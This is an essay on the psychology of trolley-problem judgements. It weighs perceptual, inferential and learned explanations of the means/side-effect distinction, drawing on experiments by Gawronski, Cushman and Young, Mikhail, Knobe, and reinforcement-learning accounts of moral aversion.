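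Studies of how time pressure affects moral judgement have produced conflicting results. Renata Suter and Ralph Hertwig found that hurried participants gave more deontological responses. *Mixed Evidence for a Dual-Process Theory of Ethical Cognition* reports that Rosas and Aguilar-Pardo found fewer such responses under extreme time pressure. Butterfill's course notes on moral psychology, *Lecture 09* (2021), report that Tinghög and colleagues found no effect of either time pressure or cognitive load.

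Bence Bago and Wim De Neys (2019) had each participant answer twice, first under a deadline and cognitive load, then immediately afterwards with neither. This design shows whether individual people change their minds, whereas comparing two groups shows only the net difference. In the vast majority of cases, people whose final answer favoured the greater good had already given that answer in the hurried phase. If thinking corrects an initial "no", many of them should have started with "no".

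#### Separating refusal from inaction

The usual dilemmas make any of these results hard to interpret. A person who refuses to push the man may be obeying a norm against killing or may simply prefer to do nothing, and cognitive load could strengthen either tendency. Bertram Gawronski and colleagues (2017) built the CNI model to separate sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to norms (N), and a general preference for inaction (I).

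The model treats each answer as the outcome of up to three steps. With probability C, the person goes by the consequences. Otherwise, with probability N, the person goes by the moral norm. If neither happens, the person chooses inaction with probability I and action with probability 1 − I. To estimate the three numbers, the experimenter needs four versions of each dilemma. In two of them a norm forbids acting, and in the other two a norm requires it, as a duty to rescue might. In each pair, the benefits of acting exceed the costs in one version and fall short in the other. The probability of choosing not to act is then:

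| | Benefits exceed costs | Costs exceed benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Norm forbids acting | (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)I | C + (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)I |
| Norm requires acting | (1 − C)(1 − N)I | C + (1 − C)(1 − N)I |

In either row, the right-hand cell minus the left-hand cell equals C. In either column, the upper cell minus the lower cell equals (1 − C)N, and dividing this by 1 − C gives N. I can then be calculated from any remaining cell.

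The standard trolley case supplies only the upper left cell, which isn't enough to estimate all three parameters. A hypothetical group with C = 0.2, N = 0.3 and I = 0.5 would refuse the sacrifice 52% of the time. If cognitive load raised I to 0.7 without changing C or N, refusals would rise to about 63%. An experimenter with only that cell would probably report that distracted people care less about saving lives, even though their concern for consequences had not changed.

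An earlier study by Paul Conway and Gawronski appeared to show that cognitive load reduces concern for outcomes, but the effect seems to have been a stronger preference for inaction. Butterfill reports that when Gawronski and colleagues measured the two separately, load increased the preference for inaction and had no significant effect on sensitivity to consequences. They concluded that load strengthens the omission bias, the tendency to judge harm by action worse than equal harm by inaction.

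Butterfill thinks that this conclusion and Bago and De Neys's can't both be right. If load makes people prefer inaction, the first answers in the two-response design should have been less utilitarian than they were. The conflict may be milder, because Bago and De Neys did observe a few people moving from "no" to "yes", which is what a modest increase in the preference for inaction would produce. But Butterfill's caution about the whole group of experiments is fair, because researchers disagree about what load does, let alone what kind of process it interferes with.

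#### Automatic doesn't mean perceptual

Even if the results had consistently shown that people distinguish means from side effects just as strongly under cognitive load and deadlines, this would show only that they draw the distinction automatically. It would not favour perception over unconscious inference or learned aversion as the explanation.

If cognitive load eliminated the distinction instead, that would count against a purely perceptual account. But the experimenter would have to check that distracted participants had taken in the story. Someone rehearsing a string of digits may miss the sentence about the boat being too heavy, and so have no basis for drawing the distinction.

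Kahane also objects that researchers have confused the process behind a judgement with its content. In Footbridge, the utilitarian answer is also the one most people find counterintuitive. When that answer is associated with more effort or different brain activity, the cause could be its utilitarian content or the effort of going against an intuition, whatever the intuition favours. Counting lives is unlikely to be the hard part, since people who refuse to push also know that five is more than one. Kahane suggests that people who would push are weighing a duty to save against a duty not to harm, which is a deontological way of thinking.

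To separate the two factors, Kahane and colleagues added dilemmas in which the deontological answer is counterintuitive, such as refusing to tell a lie that would prevent harm. They counted an answer as intuitive if at least 13 of 18 independent judges gave it without reflection. A different group then answered the dilemmas in a brain scanner. Differences in brain activity were associated almost entirely with whether an answer was intuitive, and hardly at all with whether it was utilitarian. Brain activity was strikingly similar when people approved the push, a utilitarian answer, and when they refused to tell the helpful lie, a deontological one.

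Brain scans are a rough guide to what people are thinking. In this study, counterintuitive answers were no slower than intuitive ones and came with no more activity in the areas usually linked to controlled thought. Kahane calls the support for his own alternative "rather qualified". The objection doesn't depend on the scan results. A researcher who finds that people condemn harm as a means faster than they excuse harm as a side effect still has to rule out that people just give the popular answer faster.

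### Signal detection

Signal detection theory separates how well people can tell two kinds of case apart from how readily they give one of the answers. It needs trials on which the experimenter knows the truth. Suppose viewers watch clips of one person knocking into another, and the actors did it on purpose in half of them. A hit is a "deliberate" answer to a deliberate knock, and a false alarm is a "deliberate" answer to an accidental one. With H and F as the rates of hits and false alarms, the two measures are:

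d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.84 becomes about 1. The first measure, d', is sensitivity, which grows as the viewer gets better at telling the two kinds of clip apart. The second, c, is the criterion, which is positive when the viewer is reluctant to answer "deliberate" and negative when the viewer is quick to do so.

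Now suppose that in one condition the victim gets up unhurt, and in the other the victim is injured. These are invented figures:

| | Hits | False alarms | z(H) | z(F) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim unhurt | 0.69 | 0.16 | 0.50 | −0.99 | 1.49 | +0.25 |
| Victim injured | 0.84 | 0.31 | 0.99 | −0.50 | 1.49 | −0.25 |

Viewers tell deliberate knocks from accidental ones equally well whether or not someone is injured, but an injury makes them more willing to call any knock deliberate. We would expect this sort of pattern if Knobe's side-effect effect carried over to film.

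The injury changed c but not d', which doesn't prove that it left perception alone and changed only the judgement. Jessica Witt and colleagues (2015) pointed out that a perceptual bias can also change c without changing d'. The Müller-Lyer illusion is a clear example of such a bias. If people judge whether lines are longer than a standard, first without arrow fins and then with fins that make every line look longer, the fins will make them say "longer" more often both when it's true and when it's false. Hits and false alarms rise together, so c changes and d' can stay the same.

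*Predictions and rewards affect decision-making but not subjective experience* confirms the point by experiment. The researchers biased people's choices with the Müller-Lyer illusion, with payoffs that favoured one answer, and by making one answer correct more often. All three shifted the criterion (c), though only the illusion changes how anything looks. *Perceptual Bias in Motion Discrimination* gives the same formulas and notes that c is formally a response bias. The researchers in that study still treated a shift in c as perceptual because differences in brain activity accompanied it, and the shift alone would not have justified that conclusion.

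A change in d' doesn't prove a perceptual effect either. *The Application of Signal Detection Theory to Acceptability Judgments* uses d' to measure how well people tell acceptable sentences from unacceptable ones. In its toy example, people accept 20 of 25 good sentences and 10 of 25 bad ones, which gives a d' of about 1.1. Knowledge of grammar can raise that number just as good hearing can.

*Predictions and rewards* offers a better method, which is to have participants reproduce what they saw instead of choosing between two answers. The illusion affected their reproductions, but the payoffs and base rates did not. Viewers of the filmed knocks could adjust an animation until it matched the force of the blow they had just seen. If an injury led them to set a harder blow, we could reasonably suspect that the blow had looked harder. If only their "deliberate" answers changed, the bias would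 more likely be in their judgement. Memory could still distort the reproduction, so viewers should make it as soon as possible.

None of this applies directly to verdicts of right and wrong. An experimenter can know whether an actor knocked into someone on purpose, but can't score the judgement "the push is impermissible" as a hit without first taking a position in moral philosophy.

### Shifts with context

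David Levari and colleagues (2018) found a parallel between seeing colours and making ethical judgements. Participants saw a long series of dots ranging from purple to blue and had to say whether each one was blue. When blue dots became rare, participants began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. Other participants decided whether proposals for scientific studies were ethical. When clearly unethical proposals became rare, they began to reject ambiguous ones they would previously have approved.

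The shared drift in moral verdicts and colour judgements shows that the two kinds of judgement behave alike, but not that the same perceptual machinery produces both. Any process that sorts cases by comparing them with recent ones will behave like this, whether it compares colours or arguments. A teacher who marks a run of excellent essays may become harsher on an average one, but this wouldn't show that her judgement is perceptual. The dots may not even have looked bluer. The participants may have kept seeing the same shades and stretched the word "blue" to cover more of them, and signal detection can't settle the matter because this is a shift in the criterion.

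In both the launching experiments and Levari's work on ethical verdicts, people's judgements change after a long series of similar cases. Response habits can produce such changes. Kominsky and Wenig cite an experiment by Deodato and Melcher in which people's answer on one trial influenced whether they called the next event causal. The case for perception in the launching experiments rests on the finding that the after-effect is stronger at one place on the retina. There is no comparable evidence for Levari's drift in ethical verdicts, and it is hard to imagine what it would be.

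### Checks on claims that something changes how things look

Firestone and Scholl drew up six checks to apply to the hundreds of reports that thoughts, desires or moral concerns alter perception. The checks are equally useful for testing whether a moral bias is perceptual.

- **Look for cases where the effect should vanish.** Art historians once explained El Greco's elongated figures by supposing that he had an eye defect that stretched the world. But it would have stretched his canvas too, and the two distortions would have cancelled out. Firestone applied this logic to a report that thinking about unethical acts makes a room look darker. Participants now rated the room by choosing a matching grey patch. If the world really looked darker, so would the patches, and the effect should have disappeared. It didn't, so the room can't have looked darker to them.
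- **Separate seeing from judging.** "How forceful was it?" may elicit a conclusion about the agent and not a report of how the movement looked.
- **Find out whether participants guessed the purpose.** People who held a wide rod across their bodies judged a gap to be narrower. When Firestone gave them a false explanation for the rod, that it was there to help them balance, the effect disappeared.
- **Rule out simple visual differences.** In a well-known demonstration a Black face looks darker than a White face of the same average brightness. Firestone blurred the pictures until most people no longer saw a difference in race. Even those who saw none still judged the first face to be darker, so shading in the photographs was enough to produce the effect.
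- **Control where people look.** A viewer who watches the victim's face takes in different information from one who watches the agent's hands.
- **Separate seeing from remembering.** People may recognise something faster because related items have just prepared them for it, as "nurse" does for "doctor".

Firestone's wider conclusion, that no thought ever directly changes what a person sees, is far more controversial than the checks, but researchers can use the checks without accepting it. The check on simple visual differences is probably the most important for trolley research. A film of the push would show sudden contact, a falling body and two people close together, while a film of the switch would show none of these. Viewers might react differently to the two films without registering whether the harm was a means or a side effect.

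| Method | What would favour perception | What it can settle | What it can't settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| After-effects | A change that is stronger at the adapted place on the retina | Whether vision registers a feature, such as one disc launching another | Whether moral judgement uses that feature; a missing after-effect proves little |
| Same event, different beliefs | An appearance that stays when the belief changes | Whether background information affects a verdict | Whether a persistent reaction is perceptual or learned, or whether belief changed the appearance |
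| Brief or masked display | Correct answers from a glimpse, before awareness | How much visual information people need | Whether a fast inference or memory followed the glimpse |
| Load, deadlines and two responses | Nothing specific to perception | Whether a judgement depends on controlled thought | Whether an automatic judgement comes from perception, unconscious inference or learned aversion |
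| CNI model | Nothing specific to perception | Whether a change in verdicts reflects consequences, norms or inaction | Where the sensitivity to norms or the preference for inaction comes from |
| Signal detection | Nothing from d' or c alone | Whether people discriminate better or only answer "yes" more readily | Whether a shift in criterion is perceptual |
| Reproduction | A change in the copy as well as in the answer | Whether a bias reaches beyond the choice of answer | Whether memory distorted the copy |
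| Context shifts | A shift confined to one place on the retina | Whether judgements depend on recent cases | Whether similar shifts in colour and ethics have the same source |

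## Is the pattern produced by unconscious inference about intentions?

A trolley story describes tracks, switches and bodies, and readers have to work out from these facts whether the death is a means or a side effect. According to two theories, they unconsciously infer what the agent intends. John Mikhail thinks that the mind then applies a strict rule against intentional killing, whereas Fiery Cushman and Liane Young think that people judge intentional harm more harshly, without any special rule about means.

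### Mikhail's moral grammar

Mikhail, a law professor, modelled his theory on Noam Chomsky's work on language. He thinks people judge unfamiliar actions by unstated rules, much as speakers judge unfamiliar sentences. In lecture slides, Mikhail (2017) describes moral judgement as computational, unconscious and inaccessible to introspection. He also describes it as innate, though the same rules would produce the same judgements if people had learned them.

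Cushman divides Mikhail's rules into two sets. The non-moral set turns a scene or story into an action representation, and it treats every means as a goal in its own right. If someone wants a sandwich and needs bread from the cabinet, getting the bread becomes a goal too. The moral set assigns values to outcomes (death is worse than injury, for example) and contains two prohibitions, one on killing as a goal and one on killing that the agent merely foresees. Saving a greater number of lives can lift only the second prohibition.

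Mikhail's model builds the action representation in a fixed order. It works out when things happen, what causes what, which effects are good or bad, and only then what the agent intends. At that last step it presumes that the agent has good intentions unless there is evidence to the contrary. The two trolley cases then come out like this:

| Step | Switch | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | Turning the switch sends the trolley away from the five. On its new track it kills one man. | The push puts a man in the trolley's path. The trolley kills him, and his body stops it. |
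| Good and bad effects | Five people live and one dies. | Five people live and one dies. |
| Goal, presuming good intentions | The five survive. | The five survive. |
| Means to that goal | Turning the switch; the trolley's change of track | The push; the fall; the collision |
| Status of the killing | Foreseen side effect | Means, and therefore also a goal |
| Rule | Saving more lives can justify it. | Saving more lives can't justify it. |
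| Verdict | Permissible | Forbidden |

The killing is less clearly a means than the table suggests, because the plan needs the collision but not the death. This is called the problem of closeness. The rule against intentional battery in *Universal moral grammar* helps. Battery is, roughly, touching or striking someone without their consent. The plan needs the man to be in the trolley's way when it arrives, so the battery is a means even if he survives.

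In *Universal moral grammar*, Mikhail uses "perception problem" for the question of how people understand and evaluate an action, even one they only read about. The term can make his account sound like a theory of perception, but he borrows it from linguistics, where it refers to how people understand the sentences they hear or read and is contrasted with the "production problem". He also argues that the stimulus contains too little information to explain the verdict, so the mind has to add the rest.

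That makes the process an inference under the definition used here. For instance, readers represent the action differently in the two boat cases only because they know that, in one of them, the passenger's weight is holding the boat back.

Mikhail's theory also suggests another explanation for some well-known brain scans. Greene and colleagues found that stories about harming people in "personal" ways increased activity in brain areas linked to emotion, and concluded that emotion drives the typical deontological response. Mikhail replies in *Any Animal Whatever* that the stories all describe familiar crimes or torts. Of the 25 stories, 22 appear to involve purposeful battery or intentional homicide, and two more appear to involve rape and sexual battery. Readers may therefore have recognised a wrong before they became upset.

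This is a fair objection to Greene's conclusion, but it isn't much evidence for Mikhail's rules, because nearly all the same stories would trigger a learned aversion to violence.

### Two steps without a special rule

Cushman and Young defend the derived model, a two-step account in which people see a means as more intentional than a side effect and condemn harm more when it seems intentional. They tested the first step by rewriting the stories from the 2006 study with trivial stakes. In one pair, the pilot of a boat rushes to photograph playful seals, and some seaweed falls off the back. As in the original, the loss is a means in one version and a side effect in the other.

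The researchers recruited 40 people through a Harvard study pool. Half read the 30 life-and-death stories and half read the 30 harmless ones. They rated how far the agent caused and intended the outcome, and how permissible the action was, each on a seven-point scale. The table shows the differences in cause and intention ratings between paired cases. A positive figure means that people gave the higher rating to the case involving a means, an action or physical contact.

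| | Means v. side effect | Action v. omission | Contact v. no contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless stories: caused it | −0.05 | 1.99 | 0.15 |
| Harmless stories: intended it | 1.15 | 0.69 | −0.05 |
| Life-and-death stories: caused it | 0.56 | 1.93 | 0.54 |
| Life-and-death stories: intended it | 0.67 | 1.40 | 0.70 |

In the harmless stories, participants rated means as more intentional than side effects in all six pairs, but not as more causal. They also rated all the harmless actions as about equally permissible, so moral disapproval can't have produced the difference in intention ratings. The lack of a similar difference in causal ratings counts against the proposals of Royzman and Baron and of Waldmann and Dieterich, who traced the double-effect pattern to the way people think about causes.

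Contact made no difference to ratings of cause or intention in the harmless stories. The two-step account therefore doesn't explain why people dislike pushing, and Cushman and Young suspect an emotional response instead. They also wonder whether this is why people are unusually ready to disown the influence of contact on their judgements. Someone who notices that they were reacting to contact can't defend the reaction by pointing to a difference in cause or intention.

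The life-and-death stories produced significant gaps in every comparison, including the one for contact. Cushman and Young conclude that moral judgement also influences how people assess causes and intentions, which is why they needed the harmless stories. Each group had only 20 people, so the gap sizes are approximate.

#### Attempts and accidents

A difference in perceived intention doesn't prove that perceived intention changes the moral verdict. Cushman and Young therefore ran a second experiment, with 500 people online, in which some stories left out the intention and others left out the harm.

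In one set of stories, a burglar is running from a policeman and knocks over a barrel. As a means, the barrel is supposed to hit a bystander so that the policeman has to stop and help. As a side effect, the barrel forces the policeman to dive out of the way and also hits a bystander. Some versions describe a successful plan, some a failed attempt that harms nobody, and some an accident. In yet other versions the burglar merely fails to stop a barrel from falling. Participants rated how wrong his behaviour was, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very):

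| | Intended and successful | Attempted, no harm | Accidental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means | 5.75 | 5.34 | 2.37 |
| Side effect | 5.44 | 4.67 | 2.76 |
| Action | 5.68 | 4.86 | 2.73 |
| Omission | 5.51 | 5.15 | 2.41 |

Participants judged harm used as a means to be worse than harm caused as a side effect, by about 0.3 points when the plan succeeded and 0.67 when it failed. In accidents this difference disappeared, and the averages went the other way. Cushman and Young interpret this as eliminating the distinction, and their theory doesn't predict a reversal. They expected the difference to persist in failed attempts and disappear in accidents if the distinction depends on intention, since a failed attempt involves the intention without the harm and an accident involves the reverse.

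An accidental "means", however, is a harm the agent didn't plan that turns out to be just what he needed. Mikhail's model would also give such a harm no special status, because it was never one of the agent's goals. The seaweed case fits his model too, since he agrees that people treat means as goals outside morality. So the experiments are good evidence that the double-effect pattern depends on intentions, but they don't show whether the final judgement comes from a general dislike of intentional harm or a strict rule against it.

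### Omission bias comes mainly from causes

The same experiments suggest that omission bias has a different origin, in judgements about causation more than intention. In one pair of harmless stories, Ed is driving to the theatre with a cord hanging out of his car, and the cord knocks a rock off a cliff. Jack drives past a rock that is already about to fall, and his cord would have stopped it if he had slowed down. Participants rated characters like Ed about two points higher than characters like Jack on the seven-point scale for causing the outcome. The gap in intention ratings was about a third as large.

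Mark Spranca and colleagues had already reported in 1991 that people who showed omission bias, judging a harmful action worse than an omission, also tended to see the action as more of a cause. But people might call harmful actions more causal because they already disapprove of them. In an experiment by Mark Alicke, people held a speeding driver more responsible for causing a crash if he was hurrying home to hide cocaine than if he was hurrying to hide an anniversary present. Nobody disapproves of Ed for dislodging a rock, so disapproval can't explain the gap in the harmless stories.

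In the second experiment, omission bias remained in accidents but disappeared in attempts, the opposite of the double-effect pattern. A failed attempt causes no harm, so the bias has no difference in causation to depend on. But the bias was only 0.17 points even when the harm was intended and occurred, so it could not have shrunk much in attempts.

Cushman and Young's third experiment was a better test. Causation affects people's views about punishment more than their views about wrongness. If two people drive home drunk and one hits a tree while the other kills a girl, most observers will say they behaved about equally badly but will want to punish the second driver much more. Omission bias should therefore be stronger when people assign punishment than when they judge wrongness.

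The gap between actions and omissions was larger for deserved punishment than for wrongness in all six pairs, averaging 1.34 points against 0.97. The gap between means and side effects was not larger for punishment. Cushman and Young caution that American law also punishes harmful actions more often than harmful omissions, so participants may have been echoing the law. The law may, however, have the same psychological source as the participants' judgements.

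People who then look for a principle behind their verdicts may turn a feature of causal reasoning into a moral rule. One participant in the earlier study explained, "All things being equal, inaction is more just than action." Cushman and Young think philosophers and lawmakers sometimes do the same.

### How an observer could compute an intention

An observer needs a way to infer an intention from an action. Max Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues proposed one in *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making* (2015). They represent a decision as a diagram linking the agent's options to their consequences, and the consequences to what the agent values. They then use counterfactuals to identify the intention. Roughly, an agent intends a consequence if he would have chosen differently had that consequence been the same whatever he chose.

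If turning the switch had no effect on the man on the side track, the agent would still turn it, so he doesn't intend the man's death. If turning it had no effect on the five, he would have no reason to turn it, so he does intend to save them. In Footbridge, if the push had no effect on whether the trolley hit the man, it wouldn't stop the trolley, and the agent would have no reason to push. He therefore intends the collision. The same test gives the right answers for the boat cases.

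Observers usually have to infer what an agent values from what he does. The agent who diverts a trolley from a wildflower onto a workman has such a poor reason that an observer might suspect him of wanting the workman dead. This could explain why readers think his intention was worse than that of the agent in Switch. They can infer this without first deciding that the act was wrong, as long as they assume that few people value a flower more than a stranger's life.

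Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues used the model to explain people's ratings of intention and permissibility in classic and new trolley cases. The model combines the intention with the value of the outcome, so a harmful intention counts against an action without ruling it out. In that respect the model is closer to Cushman and Young's account than to Mikhail's.

In *The Mental Representation of Human Action* (2018), Sydney Levine, Alan Leslie and Mikhail tested whether readers represent these stories in the way the theories assume. They drew each action as an "act tree", a diagram showing which things the agent did by doing others and which were side effects. They then tested the diagrams by asking people about sentences describing the action. For example, an act tree for Footbridge implies that the agent saved the five by getting the trolley to hit the man, while one for Switch does not. The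 answers supported the proposed trees for two classic dilemmas, although some surprising results needed further study.

This evidence is useful because it doesn't rely on moral verdicts. But it can't show that readers had built the whole structure before they judged the action, since they may work out the answer only when asked about means.

### Is there a strict rule?

Cushman's main objection to Mikhail is that an effect of about 0.3 points is far too weak to come from a categorical ban on killing as a means.

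Mikhail could reply with Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance, which *Universal moral grammar* adopts. People who know the rules of their language still misread long sentences. Similarly, people who know a moral rule might misread a story, doubt its details or avoid the ends of a rating scale. A sharp distinction in the rule could then produce only a small average difference in ratings.

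The reply needs support from the data, because otherwise it could be used to explain away any result. If people apply a strict rule unreliably, individual ratings should cluster around two points, near "forbidden" and near "permissible". If they instead give a little extra weight to intention, most ratings should shift slightly. Researchers could also vary the number of people saved. Mikhail's ban doesn't weaken as the number rises, so saving five hundred people should make pushing the man no more acceptable than saving five. If approval did rise, he would have to add a threshold above which the ban no longer applies.

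A ban on killing as a means also can't explain why participants judged Frank's push more harshly than Evan's use of the lever, since both men used the victim as a means. Mikhail could be right about the rule, but the difference would still need another explanation.

Cushman can explain why the effect is small. When people call a harm intentional, the agent usually wants it, believes it will happen and plans for it. Wanting and believing have large effects on moral judgement. Guglielmo (2015), in *Moral judgment as information processing*, describes one of Cushman's experiments, in which Jenny is welding in a sculpture class. People's judgements of whether she had acted wrongly depended on whether she wanted to burn her partner and believed that she would, and hardly at all on whether she did.

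Planning seems to matter much less. Cushman imagines someone who locks a meat freezer for the weekend, knowing that his uncle is inside. The uncle's death isn't part of his plan, but locking the door is still clearly immoral. In both boat cases the pilot knows that the passenger will drown and presumably doesn't want him to. Only the plan differs, and Cushman suggests that when the harm is part of the plan, the action looks slightly more like a typical intentional harm.

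Unconscious inference about intentions seems to fit the ratings better than a strict rule does. But it doesn't explain why the distinction between intended harm and harm as a side effect appears to grow when the agent uses personal force, since pulling a lever can be as much a part of someone's plan as pushing someone.

### Does the moral judgement come first?

Both accounts put the judgement of intention before the moral verdict, an order that Joshua Knobe's side-effect effect calls into question.

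In his original story, the vice-president of a company tells the chairman that a new programme will increase profits and also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care about the environment and only wants the profits. He starts the programme, and the environment suffers. Other participants read the same story with "help" in place of "harm". Most people said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally but didn't help it intentionally, although he was equally indifferent in both stories.

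Knobe concludes that people rely partly on ideas of good and bad to decide whether an action was intentional. The two-step account may therefore be circular, since people might call harm as a means more intentional because they already think it is worse. The seaweed story and other harmless stories show that this can't be the whole explanation, but ratings of the life-and-death stories suggest that moral judgement has some influence.

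#### What children say

Another possibility is that adults misunderstand the question. When asked whether the chairman harmed the environment "intentionally", they may think they are being invited to blame him. Young children are less sensitive to implied meanings, so researchers have tested whether they show the same effect.

The first studies with children were flawed because the pleasant and unpleasant versions of their stories were worded differently. In one story, a boy brings a frog to a girl's house, which will either please or upset her. In the pleasant version he brings it "just for himself", but in the unpleasant version he brings it "anyway", which suggests that he has thought about her feelings and overridden them. *The Side-Effect Effect in Children Is Robust* (Rakoczy, Behne and colleagues, 2015) removed this difference in a study of 54 German four- and five-year-olds.

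In one animated story, Anna wants to let a mouse out of its cage, but a bunny will come out too. Some children hear that the bunny's escape makes baby Timmy either happy or frightened. Others hear that Filla Land has a funny rule that bunnies are supposed to run around the room, or that they aren't. In every version, Anna says she doesn't care about the side effect.

The children called the side effect intentional more often when it frightened Timmy or broke the rule, but still in only about half of these cases. Rakoczy and colleagues found no difference between the moral stories and those about arbitrary rules, though with 23 children in each group in the main analysis, they could have missed a modest one. The results make it less likely that the effect comes only from adults reading blame into the question. They also suggest that the effect isn't specific to morality.

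#### A broken norm as evidence of intention

Guglielmo reports similar results in adults, who call it more intentional to break a dress code than to follow one. In another of Knobe's experiments, the side effect of a business decision either broke a Nazi law or complied with it. Breaking the law was the better thing to do, but 81% of participants called it intentional, compared with 30% for complying.

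Judging this way is sensible because people follow most rules by default, so someone who complies with a rule may have no particular intention to do so. When someone knowingly breaks a rule, they go ahead despite a reason to stop, so an observer learns more about what they are willing to bring about. On this interpretation, the side-effect effect is an inference about intentions that uses norms as part of the background information.

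The chairman's indifference also suggests different attitudes in the two stories. Most people object to environmental damage, so a chairman who says he doesn't care about causing it seems fairly comfortable with it. The same remark about an environmental benefit makes him sound unenthusiastic. When researchers made the harming chairman more reluctant and the helping chairman keener, people rated the two outcomes as equally intentional. In other experiments, participants who could choose from several descriptions of what he did rarely chose "intentionally". They mostly said he had "knowingly" brought about the outcome, whether it was good or bad.

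People also seldom call the harm intentional if the chairman didn't know about it, or if he felt terrible about it. So if some moral evaluation comes first, it already reflects what he knew and how he felt. Guglielmo's replies convincingly counter the idea that people first reach a verdict and then invent an intention to match.

They also raise a problem for Cushman and Young, who asked participants how far each agent "intended" an outcome without offering "knowingly" as an alternative. Some of the 1.15-point gap in the harmless stories may reflect how people use the word "intend" rather than a difference in how they represent the action. Repeating the experiment with a wider choice of descriptions would help settle this.

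The direction of the effect is a bigger problem for Mikhail's model than the order of events. In his model, people already classify outcomes as good or bad before they assign intentions. But they then presume that the agent has good intentions, which should make them reluctant to call a bad side effect intentional. The model fits the chairman's case only if the chairman's remark that he doesn't care counts as evidence against this presumption. That is plausible, but the model would need to specify how much evidence is enough to overturn it.

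#### What else affects judgements of intention

People use information about the agent as well as the act when they judge intention. Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026), in *Mental states*, review experiments in which people judged that a selfish person had acted more intentionally than an unselfish person who did the same thing. In other studies, participants attributed more intention to wrongdoers from outside their own political or racial group, even when they had the same information about what had happened. Some of these judgements may be unfair, but they clearly draw on background beliefs as well as the event itself.

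Kupfer and colleagues also report that cognitive load makes people condemn accidents more harshly, although they can still tell that the harm was accidental. Under load, people apparently work out the intention but give it less weight and rely more on the outcome. If the double-effect pattern comes from judgements of intention, load might therefore shrink the gap between the two boat cases, where the outcomes are identical. This prediction is uncertain because load has not had the same effect on judgements of attempted harm.

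## Is it learned, as an aversion to certain actions or as a rule?

Inference about intentions doesn't explain why the double-effect pattern seems to grow when the agent uses personal force. Joshua Greene and Fiery Cushman have both looked for an explanation in how people control their own behaviour. On their accounts, people react against certain kinds of action, rather than seeing that the push is wrong or working it out from the details of the case. The philosopher Shaun Nichols also traces moral distinctions to learning, but he thinks people learn rules.

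### A check on one's own plans

Before acting, a person has to choose a goal, plan steps toward it and select the movements to carry them out. Greene and colleagues proposed that the brain checks these plans and rejects those that involve harming someone. Cushman calls this mechanism an "action plan inspector".

The mechanism can respond only to what is in the plan. It rejects the plan in Footbridge, where the agent pushes a man in front of a trolley. It doesn't react to the plan in Switch, because the death isn't a step of the plan. It would also miss a planned harm that the agent's movement doesn't directly produce, such as dropping someone through a trapdoor by flipping a switch.

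So the mechanism reacts only when the harm is a means and the agent's own force delivers it, which fits the interaction that Greene and colleagues found. A planning system is a sensible place to look for such a mechanism, because planning requires information about both goals and movements.

People condemn some side effects too, and Greene leaves those to the controlled weighing of costs and benefits in his dual-process theory.

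The proposal can't explain the difference between the two boat cases, however, because the pilot uses no personal force in either of them.

### Values stored from experience

*Action, Outcome, and Value* (Cushman, 2013) uses a distinction between two ways of valuing an action, taken from reinforcement learning, the study of how machines and animals learn from reward and punishment. Model-based evaluation uses a causal model of the world to predict the action's outcome and values the action accordingly. Model-free evaluation uses a stored value that reflects how well the action has turned out in the past, with no record of why.

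Experiments with rats show the difference. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then feeds it outside the box until it wants no more, and puts it back. A rat that uses model-based evaluation should now ignore the lever, because it produces food the rat doesn't want. Rats do ignore it under some conditions, but under others they go back to pressing and leave the food on the floor, as one would expect if pressing still has the high value it acquired when they were hungry. Ayars (2016), in *Can model-free reinforcement learning explain deontological moral judgments?*, attributes this persistent pressing to a brain lesion that stops the model-based system from guiding behaviour.

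A model-free learner updates its stored values by comparing what it expected with what it got. A simple version of the update is:

Q becomes Q + 0.2(r − Q)

Q is the stored value of the action and r is how good or bad the result was. The 0.2 means that the learner corrects a fifth of its error each time. Suppose that a child starts with no feelings about pushing people, and that every push ends in tears and a telling-off, scored as r = −10. Flipping switches usually has no particular consequences, so r is about 0. With these invented numbers, the values develop like this:

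| | Start | After one | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a person | 0 | −2 | −3.6 | −4.88 |
| Flip a switch | 0 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |

When this child grows up and reads about the trolleys, a model-free evaluation will count against pushing someone but not against flipping the switch. It ignores both the five people on the track and the death of the one. Model-based evaluation, by contrast, compares one death with five in both cases and favours saving the five, if the person cares mainly about lives.

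The child may not be told off for the push until a teacher has crossed the playground. Model-free systems handle such delays by passing value back from later events to earlier ones. If an approaching teacher already has a negative value for the child, a push that brings the teacher over takes on some of that value, and whatever reliably leads to pushing can later take on some of it too.

Stored values also depend on the situation. Cushman notes that swinging a hammer at a nail can have a positive value, while swinging it at a shin has a negative one. Learners also generalise. Cushman suggests that the brain may store one value for personal force, which hitting, kicking and slapping have in common, rather than a separate value for each. If so, someone who has never head-butted anybody would still dislike the idea of doing it.

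Most people have never shot anyone, so the theory works only if people can also form these values by watching others or hearing what happens to them. Cushman cites evidence for both, though the brain signals associated with learning from other people's rewards are weaker than those for one's own. Ayars considers this evidence tentative, because some studies found the expected signal in the relevant brain region and others did not.

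### Harm as a sub-goal

Cushman uses the way people choose sub-goals to explain why they object to harm as a means even when nobody pushes the victim. People can't consider every possible step towards a goal, so it is quicker to begin with steps that have worked before. A model-free system could find these steps by treating the main goal as the situation and the choice of a sub-goal as the action. For example, "get milk" would acquire a positive value in the situation "make coffee".

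"Harm a person" would acquire a negative value in the same way, because choosing to harm people has usually led to their distress and to punishment. An agent who pushes the man has to adopt that sub-goal, while one who turns the switch needs only "divert the trolley", which has no history of bad outcomes. The death on the side track is never a sub-goal, so the model-free system has no stored value for it, and the agent considers it only through model-based evaluation.

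In the boat cases, only the pilot who has to lighten his boat adopts the sub-goal of getting rid of his passenger. Unlike Greene's proposal, the theory therefore predicts that people will judge the cases differently even though no force is used.

The theory may also explain why force matters mainly when the harm is a means. When Joe knocks a man off the narrow footbridge while running past him, he has chosen to run, not to push, so the stored value of pushing doesn't apply. When he chooses to push, the action and the sub-goal both have negative values. This would produce the interaction between force and harm as a means without a special mechanism for detecting the combination.

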